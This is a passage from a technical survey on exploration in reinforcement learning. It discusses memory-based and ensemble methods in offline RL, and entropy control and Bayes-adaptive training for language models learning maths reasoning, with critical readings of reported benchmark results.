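Sometimes randomness doesn't help, and an agent can do better only by remembering the results of its earlier actions. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) gave an agent data on only one of two slot machines. That machine paid out half the time. The agent then had 100 plays. If the unknown machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, every memoryless policy wins half its plays on average, however it mixes the two machines. An agent that tries the unknown machine ten times,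 then switches to the known one unless it has won more than five times, wins about 60% of its plays on average.

In their experiment, an agent trained with a strong enough penalty for uncertainty always played the known machine. An agent with memory and no penalty briefly tried the unknown machine before committing to one of the two. It did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the unknown machine was bad, and much better when that machine was good.

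### Memory is not enough without the right training

Computing b exactly is infeasible in most tasks, but a recurrent network can learn to approximate it by training on many tasks whose differences it has to discover by acting. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In RL², the network receives its past actions and rewards as input and learns to use them. VariBAD adds an explicit estimate of which task the agent is in, along with its uncertainty, and passes both to the policy.

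Meta-learning often gives the agent several episodes in the same environment. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), for instance, the environment changes with probability 1/n after each episode, so it lasts for n episodes on average. The agent can therefore spend the first episode exploring and use what it learns in later ones. With a single test episode, exploration helps only if it increases the total reward in that episode.

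Adding memory to an ordinary agent doesn't produce this behaviour. When Zisselman and colleagues gave PPO a recurrent network, it scored slightly higher on the training levels, but its score on new maze levels was 5.4, compared with 5.6 without recurrence. In another experiment, they hid the walls and the goal, so the agent saw only its own position and had to find its way by trial and error. It completed 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than random on new ones. It had used its memory to replay routes from the training mazes.

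An agent that can learn every training level by heart gains little from learning how to handle a mistake. Memory can help on new levels only if training leaves the agent with the same kind of uncertainty it will face in the test.

### Learning to adapt from fixed data

One way to create this uncertainty is to train the agent in several learned models that fit the data but disagree elsewhere. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't test new actions. The record usually leaves out many actions, so several different environments could have produced it, and the problem becomes an epistemic POMDP.

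Most offline methods avoid anything their recorded data doesn't cover well. Ghosh and colleagues (2022) prove that the best memoryless policy can fall far short of the best adaptive one, and that no amount of caution closes this gap. Their method trains several estimates of each action's return and, during the episode, gives more weight to those that fit what the agent has seen, so it doesn't need a model of the environment. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also treats offline learning as an epistemic POMDP, but uses learned models to plan during the test.

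Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, trains a recurrent policy in an ensemble of learned models. It picks one model at random for each simulated run, and the policy has to work out which one from what happens, as it would in the epistemic POMDP. On 33 standard datasets, mostly from simulated robots, NEUBAY performed about as well overall as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage. This makes sense because an agent gains little by looking for something better when the recorded behaviour is already good.

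NEUBAY was difficult to get working because, without a penalty for unfamiliar actions, the agent tends to overestimate their value. Versions with short simulated runs failed. Ni and colleagues found that long runs, often of 64 to 512 steps, reduce the overestimation because the agent relies more on simulated rewards and less on its own estimates of distant returns. But errors in the learned models build up over long runs, so NEUBAY stops a run when the models' predictions differ too much.

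*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that offline training should aim for policies that can keep improving, whether by learning within an episode, planning or further training. The evidence for this proposal still comes largely from simulated benchmarks.

### What these methods cost

Training an agent with memory is harder than adding an entropy bonus. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* compared several kinds of memory in simulated robots with unreliable sensors or changed mass and damping. Showing the agent its last four observations and actions, a common shortcut, lowered its score in five of six tests with changed dynamics. A recurrent network called a GRU matched or beat the other methods in all six. Newer designs, including transformers, did worse than the GRU, and training collapsed when both main parts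 of the agent used them. The hidden information here was about the robot and its sensors, so these results don't show how well memory copes with gaps in what an agent has learned.

The choice of training environments matters too. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) trains policies with limited memory to do well in the worst of many possible POMDPs. On a problem with over 100,000 POMDPs, training on randomly chosen ones led to much worse and less stable results than searching for the worst one to train on.

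Ensembles need more computing power. Ghosh and colleagues ran each of LEEP's four policies on its own graphics processor, and 50 million steps took about five hours per game. They couldn't use more policies without a large slowdown because the processors had limited memory. ExpGen trains eleven networks, although in mazes an ensemble of four scored almost as well as an ensemble of ten (8.0 compared with 8.2).

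Four policies are also a small sample of the possibilities, and Ghosh and colleagues call their approximation crude. For the picture with label probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, if each policy's top label is an independent draw from the posterior, there is a 15% chance that none of the four ranks the right label first. With ten policies, the chance is about 6%. Real ensembles probably do worse, because their members share most of their training levels and tend to make the same mistakes. When all the members agree on a wrong answer, LEEP has almost no randomness to help it and ExpGen doesn't start exploring. An agent with memory can at least rule that answer out, but if none of the models in its ensemble has the right answer, it has no good basis for choosing what to try next.

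## Does this hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model is a policy over tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. The state is the question plus the answer so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) describes training this way, as an MDP with a maximum answer length. The model takes in all the text so far before it chooses each token, so it has a memory that most game-playing agents lack. It may choose from hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with 15 actions in Procgen.

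The studies below train models on maths problems because a program can check the final answer. The model writes several answers to each problem and earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used variant of PPO, makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse-than-average answers less likely.

A language model's state is the text so far, which grows with every token, so no state repeats within one answer. Some deterministic policy is therefore at least as good as any stochastic one for a single answer, even on an unfamiliar problem. Randomness can still help in training, where the model has to find good answers before it can learn from them, and at test time if the model answers the same question several times.

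### Why entropy falls during training

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy dropped sharply early in training whenever nothing was done to prevent it, and that scores then levelled off. According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), which covers eleven models, entropy fell by 73% in the first twelfth of training. The models made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period. Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship between entropy H and score R with

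R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants for each model. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out.

The fall in entropy follows from how the updates work. For a small update of size η,

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov( log π(a | s), A(s, a) ),

where the advantage A is how much better a token turns out than the model's average choice. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. If the first is right, the covariance is 0.22 and entropy falls. If the second is right, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises. A model that is already fairly good is mostly right where it is confident, and Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracked it in a small model over 50 training steps and found that a small fraction of tokens dominated the total.

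Low entropy does no harm on problems the model has mastered, but it slows learning on other problems too. Shen proves that the size of the learning signal is at most twice the policy's entropy over a whole answer, so a nearly deterministic model barely changes, even if its answers are wrong.

The fitted curve doesn't show that low entropy causes scores to level off. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings, including improved scores from training that deliberately minimises entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with a more severe loss of entropy were also worse calibrated, so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. It also found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. Entropy may therefore still partly indicate which prompts are unfamiliar,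 although it fell on both kinds.

### How a small chance of a bad token adds up

An entropy bonus, the obvious remedy, makes the choice of every token more random, which is a problem for reasoning models because they write long answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad, a 5,000-token answer avoids every bad token with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. The same compounding makes policies that act randomly at every step fail in a deep tree.

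The figure overstates the harm, because a mistake in a tree sends the agent back to the start, while a language model can read its earlier tokens and correct them. If it corrected 99% of its bad tokens, 95% of its answers would have none left. Many odd tokens also don't change the final answer.

A large vocabulary makes it harder to keep the chance of a bad token low. Suppose one action is right and all the others have values lower by 9.5 times the temperature τ. A MaxEnt policy then picks a wrong action 0.1% of the time with 15 actions, but 88% of the time with 100,000 tokens, because the tiny probabilities of so many bad tokens add up.

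Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, saw something similar in practice when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a uniform entropy bonus. A coefficient of 0.001 had little effect on entropy, but at 0.005 entropy had exploded by step 40. The probabilities for the first token were then almost uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the answers were mostly meaningless text. They suggest that each uncertain token makes the next more uncertain.

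Shen's theoretical explanation is that the upper limit on the reward lost to the entropy bonus grows with the length of the answer and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. But the limit can grow without the actual loss growing. For a single correct answer of 3,072 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and Shen's coefficient of 0.002, the limit is about 71, while the maximum reward is 1. A simulation with 100,000 actions is better evidence. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

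### A uniform bonus or a selective one

Both papers propose limiting the entropy bonus to tokens worth exploring. Shen's method, AEnt, excludes the least likely quarter or third of tokens, depending on the model, from the entropy calculation. It also adjusts the coefficient during training to keep entropy within a chosen range.

Jiang, Li and colleagues' method, SIREN, is more selective. At each position, it calculates entropy over only the smallest set of tokens that together have most of the probability. It applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy. It also penalises the model for moving above or below its initial entropy, instead of always rewarding higher entropy.

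High-entropy positions are a reasonable target because the reasoning can often change direction there. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words such as "first", "because" and "however", and when models checked or corrected their work. The best memoryless policy for the two trees was similarly random at one junction and deterministic elsewhere. But SIREN uses the model's own entropy to select positions, so it can miss those where the model gives a wrong token high probability.

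The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six maths benchmarks for Shen and five for Jiang, Li and colleagues. In a majority vote, the model answers each question 8 or 32 times, and the most common answer counts as its final answer.

| Model and measure | No bonus | Uniform bonus | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
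| Jiang, Li and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single answers | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| The same model, majority vote | 48.7 | 49.2 | 54.6 |

The uniform bonus achieved little, and the selective methods did somewhat better. The largest gain, in the majority vote, depends heavily on two competitions with 30 questions each, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On the two larger benchmarks, SIREN beat the uniform bonus by only 0.8 and 2.4 points. Shen's figures come from the version of each model with the highest average test score, which probably inflates the results for all three methods.

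SIREN's gains seem to depend on combining token selection with the penalty that holds entropy near its initial level. Without the penalty, SIREN scored 44.3 in the majority vote and 30.6 on single answers, well below training with no bonus. With the penalty but no selection, it scored 52.3 and 43.6.

AEnt's success is harder to explain with Shen's theory. Dropping a third of 100,000 tokens lowers the logarithm of the vocabulary size only from 11.5 to 11.1, so the limit on the loss hardly changes. The automatic coefficient doesn't explain the gain either, since a constant coefficient gave similar scores with longer answers.

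Cui and colleagues instead limited the updates that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method excludes some high-covariance tokens from the update, while KL-Cov penalises large changes to such tokens. They reported on verl's *Recipe* page (2025) that KL-Cov raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion.

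Jiang, Li and colleagues got weaker results when they tried KL-Cov and Clip-Cov on their own model. KL-Cov scored 49.5 in the majority vote, about the same as a uniform bonus, and Clip-Cov scored 48.2, slightly below no bonus. They may have tuned these methods less carefully than their own. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of such training, prefers Clip-Cov to a global bonus but reports that it slowed some collapses without preventing them.

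All three studies test exploration during training. Their test questions were new maths problems much like those in training, and a higher score may only mean the model had found more correct answers to learn from. The results are not evidence that an entropy bonus helps a model with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Training a model to switch strategies

In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the same problem as Ghosh and colleagues, which is that a policy can earn the maximum training reward by memorising. They illustrate this by limiting a model's answers to 32 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. Over repeated passes through the training problems, its training accuracy rose to match that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but the 32-token model did poorly in the final evaluation.

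Their alternative is to train the model as if it did not know which answer was right. In Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected return under a posterior that it updates as it acts. Their algorithm, BARL, applies this in three steps:

1. The model writes five solutions to a training problem. Their final answers, together with the correct one, become the hypotheses.
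2. BARL works out how valuable each reasoning step would be if each hypothesis were true.
3. It averages these values, giving more weight to answers that the model finds likely and less to answers that don't fit the rewards so far.

The model therefore gets credit for moving to a plausible alternative once its first idea has failed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than the best memoryless one. Their example has four equally likely answers at the leaves of a tree. A policy that cannot react to failure gets a return of 1/4, while one that rules out failed answers gets 1. With N answers, the returns are 1/N and 1.

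Much of that gap comes from being allowed more tries. An agent with no memory that picked one of the four answers at random each time would find the right one within four tries 68% of the time. With N possible answers, its chance of finding the right one within N tries is always at least 63%. Eliminating wrong answers takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average, compared with N for random guessing, so memory saves about half of the tries. The proof also assumes that the agent can see at once whether an answer is right, which a model taking a maths test cannot do.

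One of the BARL experiments does test an unfamiliar problem. A small network chooses among the tokens 0, 1 and 2 and has 29 steps to write the token in its prompt three times in a row. The prompt is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the network soon memorised the training solutions and generalised poorly, while with BARL it improved in both training and testing. BARL did better still when its only hypotheses were 000, 111 and 222.

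BARL had an advantage, because its list of hypotheses included the test answer. The task also doesn't require randomness. A sequence of 29 tokens is just long enough to contain all 27 possible triplets, so a network that always wrote one containing them all would always succeed. A network that chose tokens uniformly at random would succeed about 52% of the time.

The maths results are closer. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks. The middle column shows a method that rewards each step for raising the model's probability of the correct answer but considers no other hypotheses.

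| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

For the two Qwen models, more than half of BARL's lead over GRPO comes from the progress reward. Considering several hypotheses adds 0.6 or 0.7 points. BARL's clearer advantage is that it needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO for the same accuracy. More frequent reconsidering doesn't explain this, since the untrained model reconsidered more than BARL did and was less accurate. These were ordinary maths benchmarks, so only the small artificial task deliberately changes conditions between training and testing.

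*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats one long answer as a series of attempts at the same problem, as in meta-learning. Its method, MRT, interrupts the model after an attempt and makes it answer immediately. The attempt earns a bonus if it has raised the chance that this answer is correct. Across five benchmarks, one small model averaged 54.5 before training, 55.0 with GRPO and 55.9 with MRT. Another averaged 44.9, 46.0 and 47.1, respectively.

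They also include a mild test on unfamiliar problems. The first of these models trained only on AIME problems. On a different competition, AMC 2023, its score fell from 83.0 to 81.5 after training with GRPO but was 83.1 after training with MRT. Qu and colleagues call AMC only "somewhat out-of-distribution", and the result shows that MRT preserved an existing skill, not that it taught the model to handle something new.

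### Revising an answer or sampling a new one

A model can also get several chances by answering the same question repeatedly from scratch. This recreates the repeated search for a hidden target, so randomness is essential here.

How much drawing many samples helps depends on how one picks the final answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. At least one of 32 samples is correct with probability 97%, so a program that can recognise a correct answer will nearly always find one. A majority vote will almost always choose the wrong answer, because voting over many samples amounts to greedy evaluation applied to final answers instead of tokens.

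Revision can do better than repeated sampling if the model can detect its failures. Otherwise it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, and revision changes 20% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong answers, its accuracy falls to 56%.

Qu and colleagues compared the two approaches using a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They cut its reasoning short at various points, made it answer, and took a majority vote over several such answers. For solutions with 6 to 10 attempts, letting the model continue worked better than voting. For solutions with 41 to 45, further attempts often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and voting after fewer attempts did better for the same amount of computation.

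The votes in this comparison shared the same partial reasoning, so they were not fully independent. In a second comparison, a model that answered directly also beat the long solutions. But that comparison counted a success if any sample was right, which assumes that someone can identify the correct one.

Training can make revision more efficient. In another experiment, Qu and colleagues taught models to find an error in their solution, go back to that step and try again. When a 3-billion-parameter model made attempts one after another, MRT reduced the tokens it needed by a factor of 1.6 compared with GRPO. The model kept only the last 2,048 tokens in view, so it could revise recent attempts but could lose track of answers it had ruled out much earlier.
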